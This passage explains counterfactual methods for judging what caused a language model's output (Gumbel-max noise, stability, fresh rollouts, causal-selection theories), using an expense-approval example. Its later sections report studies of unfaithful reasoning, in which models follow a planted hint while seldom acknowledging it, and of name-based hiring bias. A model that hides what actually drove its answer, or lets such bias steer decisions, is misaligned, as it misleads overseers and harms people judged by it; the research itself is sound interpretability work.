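Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, handle covariates and mediators in a single calculation. They treat each piece of information as a constraint on the table of possible endings, then compute the smallest and largest probabilities of causation that satisfy all the constraints. The method works when a researcher knows only part of the causal structure, and it allows more than two treatments or outcomes. In their simulations, its bounds were consistently narrower than those of two earlier methods. For a model that can approve a claim, reject it or ask for the receipt, the table would have nine cells instead of four. A researcher could add what they know about the replacements and the later steps without specifying the rest.

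## Same random numbers or fresh ones: what the model would have written

Reruns only narrow the probability that the remark about the receipt was necessary to between 1/6 and 5/6, because they don't show which ending without the remark corresponds to each ending with it. Nobody can look up that pairing for a patient who took a drug. But a language model's random choices come from software, so we might hope to find the pairing in the code, or to write code that determines it.

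Whether this would tell us what the model would have written without the remark depends on what we mean by the question. We could keep the original run's random numbers and change only the text. We could ask what the actual program would have done on that occasion, with its actual random number generator. Or the original random numbers could be irrelevant, as Beckers argues, and the answer is whatever a fresh rollout produces.

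### Adding noise to each token's probability

Ordinary sampling lays the probabilities end to end and uses one random number to pick a token. The *Gumbel-max method* uses a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary:

1. For each token, draw a number u between 0 and 1 and convert it to g = −ln(−ln u). Values made this way follow the *Gumbel distribution*.
2. Add g to the natural logarithm of the token's probability.
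3. Choose the token with the highest total.

This method picks each token with exactly its assigned probability, so someone who sees only the outputs can't tell it from ordinary sampling. But it separates the network's contribution (the probabilities) from chance (the values of g). To find out what the model would have written after a different text, a researcher recomputes the probabilities, adds the same noise values and again picks the token with the highest total.

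Suppose that a model's next token will be "approve", "ask" (for the receipt) or "reject", and that an edit to the earlier text changes the probabilities:

| | Approve | Ask | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the original text | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Noise | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Total | −0.82 | −0.41 | −0.52 |
| Probability after the edited text | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Total with the same noise | −2.20 | 0.28 | −0.29 |

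The model wrote "ask" in the original run and, with this noise, would have written "ask" after the edit too.

Chatzi and colleagues built the method into two open models with about 8 billion parameters each. At each step, they save the state of the random number generator, which is only 16 whole numbers in one common software library, and recreate the noise from it. This takes much less memory than storing a noise value for every token in the vocabulary at every step.

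In one test, a model had written a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and loses everything. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model rewrite the rest. With fresh random numbers, the new story diverged from the original within a few words. When the model reused the original random numbers, the story matched word for word through the next sentence before diverging, and it ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love. The researchers then changed single tokens in the answers to 2,000 ordinary questions. On average, rewrites that reused the original random numbers were closer to the original answers than rewrites that used fresh ones.

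Most existing text comes without any stored noise. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, infer it afterwards. The noise must have put the token that the model wrote on top, so for each position in the text they:

1. draw a value for the highest total and assign it to that token;
2. draw totals for all the other tokens, allowing only values below the highest;
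3. subtract what the network contributed to each total, which leaves the noise.

Each pass produces one set of noise that could have led to the original text, and many passes give a distribution of alternative texts. Ravfogel and colleagues used this to look for side effects of changing a model's weights. In one case they edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome. They took 75 sentences in which the unedited model had mentioned the Louvre and Paris, and generated what the edited model would have written with the same noise. About 55% of the new sentences put the museum in Rome and 45% still put it in Paris. Many also changed in ways unrelated to the museum's location.

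### Counterfactual stability

The main argument for Gumbel noise is that it doesn't change the output without a reason. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, call this property *counterfactual stability*. Suppose that outcome i occurred, that the outcomes had probabilities p, and that a change would have given them probabilities p′. Another outcome j could then have replaced i only if

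p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ

A change can switch the output from i to j only if it multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model chooses between two tokens, A with a probability of 0.6 and B with 0.4, and writes A. If an edit to the earlier text had raised the probability of A to 0.7 and lowered that of B to 0.3, the model would still have written A, because the edit made A more likely. If the model had originally written B, there would be a 1 in 4 chance that the edit would have changed it to A.

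The Gumbel-max method has this property because changing the probabilities adds ln(p′ / p) to each token's total. The original token already had the highest total, so another token can overtake it only if ln(p′ / p) is larger for that token than for the original.

With two outcomes, stability is the same as monotonicity, the assumption that a step never prevents an output that it generally makes more likely. Ordinary sampling with two outcomes also satisfies this assumption, as long as the tokens stay in the same order. With three or more tokens, the methods can disagree. The next table shows what the edit would have done to each original token in the approve, ask or reject example, with ordinary sampling laying out the tokens in that order.

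| Original token | Gumbel-max, same noise | Ordinary sampling, same random number | Fresh draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve 25%, ask 39%, reject 36% | Approve 25%, ask 75% | Approve 10%, ask 40%, reject 50% |
| Ask | Ask 100% | Ask 50%, reject 50% | Approve 10%, ask 40%, reject 50% |
| Reject | Ask 11%, reject 89% | Reject 100% | Approve 10%, ask 40%, reject 50% |

Averaged over all the original runs, every column gives 10% approvals, 40% requests for the receipt and 50% rejections, so no number of reruns could show which column is right.

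The middle column breaks the stability condition. The edit doubled the probability of "ask" and multiplied that of "reject" by only 1.25, yet half of the runs with "ask" would have switched to "reject". "Ask" originally covered random numbers from 0.4 to 0.6 but covers 0.1 to 0.5 after the edit, so 0.55 now gives "reject". If "ask" had come first in the order, every run with "ask" would have kept it. Oberst and Sontag give a similar example with four outcomes, in which swapping the last two in the order completely changes the verdict. In a language model, the order of tokens is an arbitrary feature of the vocabulary, so it seems a poor basis for deciding what caused a rejection.

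Stability is meant to exclude such oddities, but it is an assumption. *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022) describes it as an axiom in general, which experiments can check only for a special class of models. According to Chatzi and colleagues, Martin Haugh and Raghav Singal have argued that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application, and that it can permit some of the odd results it was meant to exclude. It also doesn't single out the Gumbel-max method, since other methods satisfy it and give different counterfactuals.

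Ravfogel and colleagues give another reason to choose Gumbel noise. Suppose a sampler adds independent noise from one distribution to every token's score and picks the token with the highest total. With more than two tokens, only Gumbel noise then gives the softmax probabilities. Researchers have long used models of this form to describe human choices, and Ravfogel and colleagues cite that precedent to justify using one themselves. This is a reasonable way to pick one method out of many, but it isn't evidence about how the sampler worked in any particular run.

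### One stable token after another

Stability applies to each token separately, so it doesn't guarantee a stable decision at the end of a trace. Suppose for simplicity that everything after step 2 of the expense trace depends on a single "yes" or "no". When the trace includes the remark about the receipt, the model writes "Does this claim meet the policy?", answers "no" 60% of the time, and then rejects the claim. It answered "no" in the employee's run.

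Without the remark, the model might have asked the same question and written "no" 50% of the time. With the same random numbers, its answer would then have changed to "yes" only if "no" had been chosen by a narrow margin. Under this aligned mechanism, the probability that the remark was necessary for the "no" is 1/6.

Without the remark, the model might instead have asked, "Is anything wrong with this claim?" Answering "no" would then lead to approval. The noise that favoured "no" in the original run would usually favour it again, as under the opposed mechanism. The probability is now 5/6, even though the rejection rates are the same and the sampler satisfies stability at every token.

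Both figures assume that the "yes" or "no" comes at the same position in the two texts. If one question is a token longer than the other, the answers get unrelated noise, and the probability is 1/2. One extra word shifts the noise for everything after it, even when the two texts start out almost identical, as with Lyra and Maeve.

Reusing the noise therefore gives a definite answer for any pair of texts, but the answer may depend on how the model happens to phrase its reasoning. Someone must also supply the alternative text, because the model would write step 2 again if given the old noise and an unchanged prefix. In their test on ordinary questions, Chatzi and colleagues set the original token's probability to zero and drew a replacement from the remaining tokens.

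### The program's own random numbers

An investigator might object that nobody sampled the employee's decision with Gumbel noise. If the company's software used ordinary sampling, the relevant counterfactual is what that software would have done.

The program's random numbers almost certainly came from a *pseudo-random number generator*, a deterministic algorithm that turns a starting value, the *seed*, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. With the same weights, prompt, software and seed, the program would produce the same text every time, unless rounding differences interfered. The uncertainty in the employee's case is then what Lewis called counterfeit chance, since hidden details had already settled the outcome. So the question of whether the program would have approved the claim without the remark seems to have a yes or no answer.

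With this seed, the program was bound to write the remark. It would have written something else only if something earlier had been different, and what it would have written next depends on what we suppose was different. If the seed had been different, all the later random numbers would have changed too, and the result would be a fresh rollout. If someone had replaced the remark by hand, we have to decide which random numbers the program would have used next.

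That decision matters whenever the replacement has a different length. Suppose that step 2 is 12 tokens long and its replacement is 15. In the original run, the first token of step 3 used the 13th random number after the end of step 1. In the edited run, there are at least three candidates for the first token after the replacement:

- the 16th number, if the program had written the longer sentence itself and used up a number for each token;
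- the 13th, if the researcher pastes in the sentence and lets the generator carry on from where step 2 ended;
- the first number in the whole sequence, if the researcher restarts the program on the edited text with the original seed.

Setting the same seed and resubmitting the text gives the third option. Chatzi and colleagues warn that this isn't enough to reproduce the original randomness. Their algorithm follows the second option, so the first token after the edit gets the noise that followed the original passage. That aligns the two texts at the edit, but it can't keep the noise matched to the same words once the texts later differ in length.

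The literal approach also counts some things as causes that seem irrelevant. If the seed comes from the computer's clock, the model might have approved the claim had the employee pressed the button a second later. The timing then passes the but-for test. The seed also passes the probability-raising test, and it raises the chance of rejection more than any step in the trace does, from 52% to 100%. But learning this wouldn't help the employee with the next claim, since the same seed might lead to approval if the claim contained one more word.

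Beckers uses such a case to argue against the literal reading. Someone runs a model on Tuesday, and the time of execution sets the seed. What the model would have written in response to a different prompt then depends on whether we imagine running that prompt on Tuesday or Wednesday, although the day is irrelevant to the question.

The seed is what an investigator should be looking for if a faulty generator keeps returning low numbers, or if an operator tries one seed after another until the model rejects a claim. Otherwise the seed does influence the output, but we learn almost nothing from it.

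### A fresh draw as the whole answer

Beckers proposes what he calls the *simple semantics*. To find out what a model might have written in response to a different prompt, we give it that prompt and see what it writes. We repeat this until we know how often each output occurs, and then there is nothing more to find out. His case for this rests on three premises:

1. Statements about what a system would have done should follow the system's intended interpretation, and a language model is intended to choose tokens truly at random according to its probabilities.
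2. In a truly random process, the original run shows only what followed from the actual causes. It carries no information about what would have followed from different ones.
3. Each token depends on all the text before it, so a change to the prompt changes the causes of every later token.

All the later tokens would therefore be fresh draws. Beckers proves this for changes to the prompt, but the same reasoning applies to a step in the middle of a trace. The text before the step stays the same, and everything after it is a new rollout, so a researcher who has resampled from the edited prefix already has the full answer.

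In support of the first premise, Beckers points out that computer scientists usually interpret probabilistic programs in this way, treating the probabilities as basic and ignoring how the machine produces them. A deployed sampler, however, does have a mechanism. If the company has logged the state of its random number generator, a sentence such as "this program would have approved the claim if we had pasted in that replacement" is true or false even if we call the process random, and an engineer can check which.

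In practice, though, the fact is a weak basis for either a complaint or a defence, because an engineer can reverse it without changing how often the model does anything. The company could replace ordinary sampling with another method that has the same probabilities, and no user would notice. Yet the share of rejections in which the remark was necessary might go from 1/6 to 5/6.

The second premise is more plausible than it may sound, because Beckers doesn't let everything vary. Following Lewis's idea of the closest possible world, he holds that if all of an event's causes stay the same, so does its outcome. If the person who declined a bet on a coin toss had accepted it, the coin would intuitively have landed the same way, and Beckers's rule agrees because the bet wasn't among the causes of how the coin landed. The rule would also hold fixed anything in an agent's surroundings that doesn't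 depend on the agent's text, such as an email that was going to arrive anyway.

The third premise is the most open to objection, because it treats every change in the text as a change in the causes, however slight its effect. Beckers describes a variable with 1,000 equally likely values, which stay equally likely when its cause changes. On the simple semantics, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the value would have been the same, while on the stable alternative it certainly would have been. Suppose that adding a comma to a prompt would shift a model's probabilities by a billionth. On this account, the output would certainly have been the same if no comma had been added, but a long output would almost certainly have been different if one had, even though the comma has practically no influence on it. The Gumbel-max method avoids this jump, since a tiny shift in a token's probabilities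 gives only a tiny chance of a different token.

Beckers can reply that this is what true randomness means, and that the contrary intuition comes from picturing a hidden mechanism. The reply is consistent, but it means that the chance of approval under a different opening can't by itself show that step 1 mattered. If replacing step 1 with a different opening left the rejection rate at 0.52, the simple semantics would still give a 48% chance that the model would have approved the claim with that opening.

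### Stability as an optional bias

Beckers regards stability as a bias that we can add to the simple semantics when it suits our purpose, but he thinks it is the wrong bias for explanation. To explain an output, people often look for a small change to the input that would have led to a very different output. A method that keeps the output as close as possible to the original makes such changes harder to find.

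That is a good reason not to use stability in a search for influential changes. It is a weaker reason when we already have a candidate, such as the remark about the receipt, and want to know whether it changed the outcome of one run. A fresh draw may end differently by chance alone, and stability helps us avoid attributing that difference to the remark.

Beckers also objects that Gumbel noise adds more than stability requires. In one of his examples, a change makes the original output impossible and leaves two outputs with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60. The simple semantics keeps those probabilities, but the Gumbel-max method shifts them to 0.35 and 0.65, and Beckers sees nothing in the original run to justify the shift. He would instead apply stability directly, by taking the probabilities for a fresh draw, ruling out every output that violates the stability condition, and rescaling the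 rest.

Beckers's stable rule is simpler, but it doesn't preserve the overall rates. In the approve, ask or reject example, a run could end in approval after the edit only if it had originally ended in approval, which 40% of runs did. The rule gives those runs a 10% chance of still ending in approval, so only 4% of all runs would. Actual reruns from the edited text would end in approval 10% of the time. The Gumbel-max method also gives 10%, because it pairs up outcomes without changing their frequencies. A company that applied the stable rule to all its past decisions would predict the wrong number of approvals. The plain simple semantics doesn't have this problem.

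### Was the remark necessary this time?

For the missing receipt, the approaches give these results:

| What stays the same | Chance that the model would have approved the claim without the remark |
|---|---|
| The noise, if the model would have asked itself the same question | 1/6 |
| The noise, if it would have asked the opposite question | 5/6 |
| The program's generator and seed | 0 or 1, once we specify how the text came to be different |
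| Only the text before the remark | 1/2 |

The last figure, 1/2, is the same for every run that contains the remark, whatever happened later in the run. The probabilities 1/6 and 5/6 express uncertainty about noise that took particular values in the employee's run. On the simple semantics, there are no such values to be uncertain about, because 1/2 is the chance of approval in a situation that never arose.

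If that is right, no fact about the employee's run makes it true that the model would have approved the claim without the remark. "The remark was necessary this time" is then false on Lewis's view of counterfactuals and neither true nor false on Stalnaker's. The company also can't truthfully say that the model would have rejected the claim anyway. Both sides can say that the remark raised the chance of rejection from 50% to 60%, but on this view the but-for question has no yes-or-no answer for a tribunal to find.

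The simple semantics seems the best default for questions about the model, such as whether the company should stop it from remarking on receipts. Anyone who can use the model can apply it, without access to the sampler. Beckers suggests that it could also test a model's explanations of itself. We could ask a model what it would have answered to a different prompt, then compare its reply with what it writes when given that prompt.

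Shared noise is better for producing a close variant of an existing text. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) uses it to show students how they could improve their own essays. The method infers the noise that would have led a language model to write the student's essay, then replays that noise while the model writes a version that deserves a different mark. On essays by university students learning English, the new versions scored 0.48 for similarity to the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31–0.33 for three other methods, and they matched the intended mark more closely. Adjusting the strength of the noise controls the similarity. The inferred noise played no part in how the student wrote the essay, so the new version is a useful example but doesn't show what that student would have written.

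Shared noise can also make comparisons more efficient, because less of the difference between two runs comes from luck. Chatzi and colleagues had a model invent profiles of people, then changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the profile with the same noise. Most of the men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most of the women's stayed the same or rose when they became men. The median incomes of the original men and women were identical, so simply comparing the two groups would not have revealed this. Fresh rollouts from the edited profiles would have the same average effect, but measuring it would probably take a larger sample.

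Oberst and Sontag use shared noise to choose cases for review. In a simulation of patients with sepsis, they pair each patient's record with the course the illness might have taken under a computer's treatment plan, so doctors can examine the cases where the two differ most. Doctors can disregard a pairing they disagree with.

Using the pairing to decide who was responsible is riskier. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies Gumbel noise to groups of agents, with separate noise for each agent's actions and observations and for changes in their surroundings, so that definitions of actual cause can be applied to a single run. But if an agent is responsible under this sampler and not under another with the same probabilities, the finding depends on the choice of sampler as well as on what the agents did.

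## Choosing one cause among many difference-makers

Suppose the employee and the company now agree on all the numbers. They accept that the remark about the missing receipt raised the chance of rejection, that "so I should reject it" raised it much more, and that both were causes of this rejection. They can still disagree about *the* cause. The employee blames the remark, an engineer blames the sentence after it, and the finance director blames the company policy quoted in the prompt, which requires receipts.

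To choose one cause among many difference-makers, someone has to decide what to compare each event with, how finely to divide the text and how far back to look. Running more rollouts doesn't help with any of these decisions.

### Rejected rather than what?

As we saw earlier, the effect of the remark is 0.08, 0.10 or 0.16, depending on what replaces it. The alternative to the outcome matters too. On a fully contrastive account, a causal claim has four parts: one event rather than another caused one outcome rather than another.

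Suppose that the model can also ask the employee for the receipt, with these chances:

| | Reject | Ask for the receipt | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the remark | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Without it | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Among runs that end in either rejection or approval, the remark raises the share of rejections from 56% to 86%. Among runs that end in either rejection or a request for the receipt, it lowers the share of rejections from 83% to 67%. The remark therefore helps to explain why the model rejected the claim rather than approving it, but not why it did so rather than asking for the receipt. An employee who has the receipt probably wants to know why the model didn't ask for it. That explanation must involve something other than the remark, perhaps a prompt that never mentions asking.

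### Words, sentences and plans

The advantages of the words in a sentence sum to the advantage of the sentence, but a single word can still have a higher advantage than the whole sentence. Suppose that when the model begins step 2 with "The receipt is", it usually continues with "attached", so the chance of rejection falls from 0.52 to 0.45 after those three words. In this run it writes "missing", and the chance rises to 0.60. The word "missing" has an advantage of 0.15, while the whole sentence has an advantage of 0.08.

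Someone could also treat steps 2 and 3 as a single plan to reject the claim because the receipt is missing. The plan's advantage is 0.46, nearly all of the 0.48 rise in the chance during the run.

When a researcher deletes text instead, removing several sentences together can have an effect that removing any one of them doesn't. For example, if the model mentions the missing receipt twice, the output may change only when both mentions are deleted. Any ranking of causes therefore depends on how the researcher divided the text. Sentences are a sensible default for a complaint, because a person can accept or dispute a sentence but not the word "missing" on its own. Tokens are better for an engineer who wants to find the exact point where the run could have gone differently.

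### The last step and the prompt

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a *proximate* cause of an effect from a *distal* cause, which acts through the proximate one. In its example, unprotected sex causes AIDS only by causing HIV infection, but both the sex and the infection are causes.

In a reasoning trace, the most proximate cause of an output may do little more than state that output early. Macar and colleagues studied a model that screens job candidates and found that traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in "no" 99% of the time. But the sentence itself had a minuscule effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. Step 3 of the expense trace, by contrast, has an advantage of 0.38 because the decision was still open when the model wrote it. The engineer is right that the model settled on rejection at this step, but the employee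 wanted a reason and learns only that the model wrote that it should reject the claim before rejecting it.

The prompt is an earlier possible cause. Every rollout includes it, so it has no score until a researcher varies it. Suppose deleting the policy's sentence about receipts lowers the rejection rate before step 1 from 0.52 to 0.12. The sentence then has an effect of 0.40, slightly larger than that of step 3. The researcher could equally have varied the claim amount, the temperature or the model's training, and any of these might have had a larger effect.

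People also tend to overlook factors that are always present. Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, cites experimental evidence from Cheng and Novick (1991) that people don't judge such factors, like oxygen almost everywhere on Earth, to be causes at all. That may be a reasonable habit in daily life, but in a resampling test, a factor may be always present only because the design holds it fixed. If the prompt is held fixed, people may overlook its effect on the output and the responsibility of whoever wrote it.

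A researcher can't simply add the policy's score of 0.40 to the steps' scores. If the policy makes the model more likely to remark on receipts, part of its effect passes through step 2, and the total would count that part twice. To find out how much of a prompt's influence passes through the reasoning text, the researcher can change the prompt while keeping the reasoning fixed.

### Moving hinted reasoning to a prompt without the hint

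Macar and colleagues did this with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge. Some prompts included a hint in favour of a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." The experiment had three stages:

1. The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. The team kept 40 questions where the hint made the hinted answer more likely by over ten percentage points.
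2. For each question, they picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.
3. They cut the trace after each sentence, placed the text up to the cut after the same question without the hint, and drew 100 samples.

In Du and colleagues' experiment, the expert's opinion stayed in the prompt while the model reasoned. Here the hint has been removed, so it can affect the answer only through the text it has already influenced.

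The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the hinted trace, usually without a large jump at any one sentence. Across all the traces collected, the word "Wait", which often introduces a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the prompt included a hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which a hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back and check.

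The rise alone is weak evidence of a nudge. The team had picked traces that ended in the hinted answer, and a model that receives most of such a trace will probably finish it in the same way, whatever produced it. *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, an undated write-up of a small replication, supplies a useful comparison. It gives the larger model's hinted traces to two smaller models, and then does the same with traces that reached the correct answer without a hint. The table shows how often each small model gave the answer that the trace was heading for:

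| Model that continued the trace | Hinted trace: none of it | Hinted trace: all of it | Correct trace: none of it | Correct trace: all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion parameters | 30% | 93% | 33% | 91% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 30% | 77% | 36% | 84% |

Biased and correct reasoning influenced answers about equally. When the Qwen model didn't adopt a trace's answer, it was usually because it was already more likely to give a different one, and this was true of correct traces as well as hinted ones. According to the write-up, the original 47 problems include only 38 different questions, so there is slightly less evidence than the number of traces suggests.

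The gradual shape of the rise is still informative. If no sentence accounts for much of the rise, there is no good reason to pick one as the step through which the hint worked. The missing "Waits" are even harder to attribute to a step. When the hint made the model less likely to reconsider, it acted through a sentence the model never wrote, so scoring each sentence in the trace can't capture that effect.

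### Many small effects in a hiring decision

In the job-candidate study, Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview someone for a mid-level IT position. Each résumé came in four versions that were identical except for the name, which suggested a Black or White man or woman. The team used eight prompts on which the model's answers varied across samples, with an average of 46% "yes".

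To measure small effects without drawing hundreds of rollouts from every sentence, the researchers generated 500 traces for each version of each résumé and drew one rollout from each sentence. They then sorted each résumé's sentences into 32 clusters of similar meaning and averaged the change in the rate of "yes" within each cluster. Clusters are coarser than sentences, but using them makes the estimates much more reliable.

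Even the largest effects were modest. Reminders that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the rate of "yes" by up to 7.5 percentage points, presumably because the bar is lower for an interview than for a job. The largest drop, 5.9 points, followed the remark that a candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish. Most of the other listed effects were between 0.5 and 3 points.

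The team reports that remarks about overqualification were among the most damaging. For one résumé, "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the rate by 2.7 points. Yet "So maybe he's overqualified" is among the five sentences that raised the rate most for four of the eight résumés. The choice of contrast may explain this. If the model was otherwise likely to write that the candidate was definitely overqualified, a "maybe" would raise the rate by comparison.

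Sentences that the model wrote more often for Black women than for White men tended to raise the rate of "yes" more. The correlation was 0.25 (p = .004), so differences in frequency account for only about 6% of the variation in the effects. This is consistent with a bias that shifts many sentences slightly.

Macar and colleagues also estimate that the sentences mediate 77.5% of the effect of the candidate's name, on average across the eight résumés. They use a regression that predicts each decision from the name and from which of 16 kinds of sentence appear in the trace. The result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. They note that this analysis doesn't use resampling. This matters because a sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is no" predicts the decision almost perfectly while hardly affecting it. If any of the 16 kinds include conclusions like this, they could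 account for much of the 77.5%. The figure is evidence that the text reflects the bias, but it doesn't show how much of the bias would disappear if a researcher changed the text.

### Influence that leaves no words behind

A hint that stays in the prompt can also affect each new word directly, whatever the model has already written. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) isolates this influence by running the same response through the model after two prompts, one with a hint and one without, and comparing the next-token probabilities at every position. The response is identical in both runs, so any difference comes from the prompt.

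The experiment used posts by people asking whether they had been in the wrong. The suggestion was "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." It lowered final-answer accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for the small model Gemma-4-E4B-it, and from 72.3% to 62.5% for a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers searched 500 responses to the suggestion from each model and found that Gemma acknowledged it in at least four and DeepSeek in 113.

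To locate the influence, Im and colleagues trained a small extra network to edit the model's internal activity halfway through its layers, so that its predictions after one prompt matched those after the other. The edits that mattered most were often at spaces, line breaks and punctuation marks, or in the question at the end of the prompt. The team then tested these positions in the original model by copying the activity there from a run with one prompt into a run with the other. This removed 16.2% of the difference in predictions for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek, measured by KL divergence. Copying from the chosen positions removed 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as copying from the same number of random ones.

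According to the paper's abstract, these positions carry "a substantial part" of the suggestion's influence. The comparison with random positions shows that these positions matter, but more than 80% of the difference remained after the copying. The patched model can still use other parts of the text, including the suggestion itself if it is in the prompt.

The result is also relevant to how finely to divide a trace. A resampling test would give a routine line break a score close to zero, because the model would almost always write it there anyway. The network's activity at that line break may still carry some of the suggestion's influence. Words and sentences are convenient units for people reading the trace, but they may not match the units of the computation.

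### Declining to choose

One way to settle the disagreement between the employee, the engineer and the finance director is to stop looking for a single cause. David Lewis wrote that he had "nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination", by which people call one factor the cause and the rest mere conditions. On his view, the policy, the remark and step 3 are each a cause of the rejection if they pass his test. John Stuart Mill held in 1843 that the cause, strictly speaking, is the whole set of conditions that together produce the effect, which would make all three parts of one cause.

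This rule works well for an investigator who wants a complete list, but it is less useful to a company deciding what to change, because the list will also include the employee's trip and the invention of the receipt. Woodward agrees with Lewis that people can judge whether something is a cause without singling it out from the others, but he denies that singling one out is arbitrary. Experiments have found that people choose among causes in regular ways.

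### Choosing the unusual cause

In a story that Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser used in 2008, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both usually do. One morning a professor and an assistant each take a pen, and she has none left when she needs to write down an important message. Most people say the professor caused the problem, although it wouldn't have happened without the assistant either.

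Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) proposed that people pick out causes that are abnormal, either because they are rare or because they break a rule. Beckers and Vennekens (2015), in *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic*, argue that rarity and rule-breaking should be treated separately. They give a professor a 70% chance of taking a pen and an assistant an 80% chance, so neither event is rare. They then allow a second, lower probability for how often the professor would take a pen if he behaved as he should.

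Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Knobe turned the idea into a formula in 2017. If P(C) is the probability of the candidate cause, its score is

(1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

Necessity is 1 if the effect would not have happened without the cause, and 0 otherwise. Sufficiency is the probability that adding the cause would bring about the effect in a situation where neither had happened. The effect required both people to take a pen, so necessity is 1 for each person, and sufficiency is the probability that the other person takes one. With the ordinary probabilities, the professor scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.86 and the assistant scores 0.76. If we replace the professor's 70% with the 10% that the rules might lead us to expect, he scores 0.98 and the assistant scores 0.28, which is much closer to what people say.

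When either of two causes would have been enough alone, the more common one scores higher on the formula, and people choose it too. One explanation is that people choose the cause that would be the best target for an intervention. If two diseases are each fatal and a patient has both, preventing the more common disease would save more lives in future. But the formula doesn't always match people's choices. Woodward describes an experiment by Tobias Gerstenberg and Icard in which a ball passes through a gate only if two other balls both get past their blockers. When both were blocked, the ball that was usually blocked scored higher on the formula, but people chose each ball equally often.

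Suppose the expense model rejects a claim exactly when the policy requires receipts and the model generates a remark that one is missing. The policy is in every prompt, and the remark appears in 20% of runs. The remark then scores 1 and the policy 0.20, which supports the employee. But suppose small claims need no receipt under the company's handbook, so the policy shouldn't have been in the prompt. If we therefore give the policy a probability of 10%, it scores 0.92 and the remark 0.82. The scores change only because we judge the prompt by a different standard; the model and the run are the same.

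A more serious problem is that the actual expense model leaves rejection partly to chance. The formula then needs the probability that the remark was necessary in this run, and we can only show from reruns that this probability is between 1/6 and 5/6. The remark's score could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.87, depending on how we pair the random numbers. If we use fresh draws, as Beckers recommends, the remark scores 0.52, but an equally common remark that the amount is in euros scores 0.49, even though it has no effect on the decision. Woodward notes that the main experiments behind the formula used set-ups without chance, where this problem doesn't arise.

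### Sampling what might have happened

*Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection* (Quillien and Lucas, 2023) proposes that people imagine many ways a situation could have gone and choose the cause most strongly correlated with the effect across them. They more often imagine possibilities that were likely beforehand and those that resemble what happened. For each independent variable, the model keeps the actual value with probability s and otherwise draws a new one from the variable's usual distribution.

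In their main example, Alice draws one ball from each of two boxes and wins if both are coloured. One ball in ten is coloured in the first box, and four in ten in the second. She draws two coloured balls and wins. If s is 0.73, the value that best fits their new experiments, people would imagine her drawing a coloured ball from the first box 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.10 ≈ 76% of the time, and from the second about 84% of the time. Across these imagined games, winning correlates at 0.75 with drawing a coloured ball from the first box and at 0.58 with drawing one from the second. The model therefore predicts that people will mostly credit the rarer ball.

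Correlation solves the problem of the euros, because a remark with no effect gets a score of zero. If we use fresh draws for everything after each step and treat the steps as separate variables, the expense trace gives these scores:

| Candidate | What the person imagines could have been different | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The remark about the receipt | Step 2 | 0.08 |
| "So I should reject it" | Step 3 | 0.55 to 0.90, depending on how often the model writes it |
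| The policy on receipts | Nothing in the prompt | None, because the policy never varies |
| The policy on receipts | The policy, which had an even chance of not requiring receipts | 0.27 |

The sentence that nearly restates the output scores highest, but it is the least helpful answer for the employee. Nothing in the model favors earlier causes. The policy gets a score only when someone imagines a different policy. A resampling test has the same limitation, except that here the limit is a person's imagination.

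The evidence for this model is good but doesn't yet rule out the alternatives. Quillien and Lucas found that it fitted data from earlier studies well, but so did the necessity and sufficiency formula, and so did a version with s set to zero, which ignores what actually happened. They designed new experiments to distinguish the theories. In one, a player draws one ball from each of three urns and wins if at least two are coloured. Each urn holds 20 balls, of which 1, 10 and 19 respectively are coloured. When all three drawn balls are coloured, people give most credit to the one from the urn with 10, so they don't simply choose the rarest event. Woodward replies that the older theories can explain this too, if people first pick the most likely winning pair and then the rarer ball within it.

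Few of these experiments resemble a reasoning trace, where every causal link is probabilistic and some causes are much closer to the effect than others. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) tests people on a situation with both features. A new model, the Exogenous Sampler, specifies the mental steps behind people's judgments. It matched the leading models, though all of them had shortcomings.

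### The employee, the engineer and the finance director

These theories rely partly on facts about the model. After step 1, it writes a remark about the receipt 20% of the time, which anyone can check by resampling. But this rate describes what the model tends to do from that point, and it would be the same if this run had ended in approval. The theories also rely on what the company ought to have written in its policy, which is not a fact about the model, and on which alternatives the person asking the question chooses to consider.

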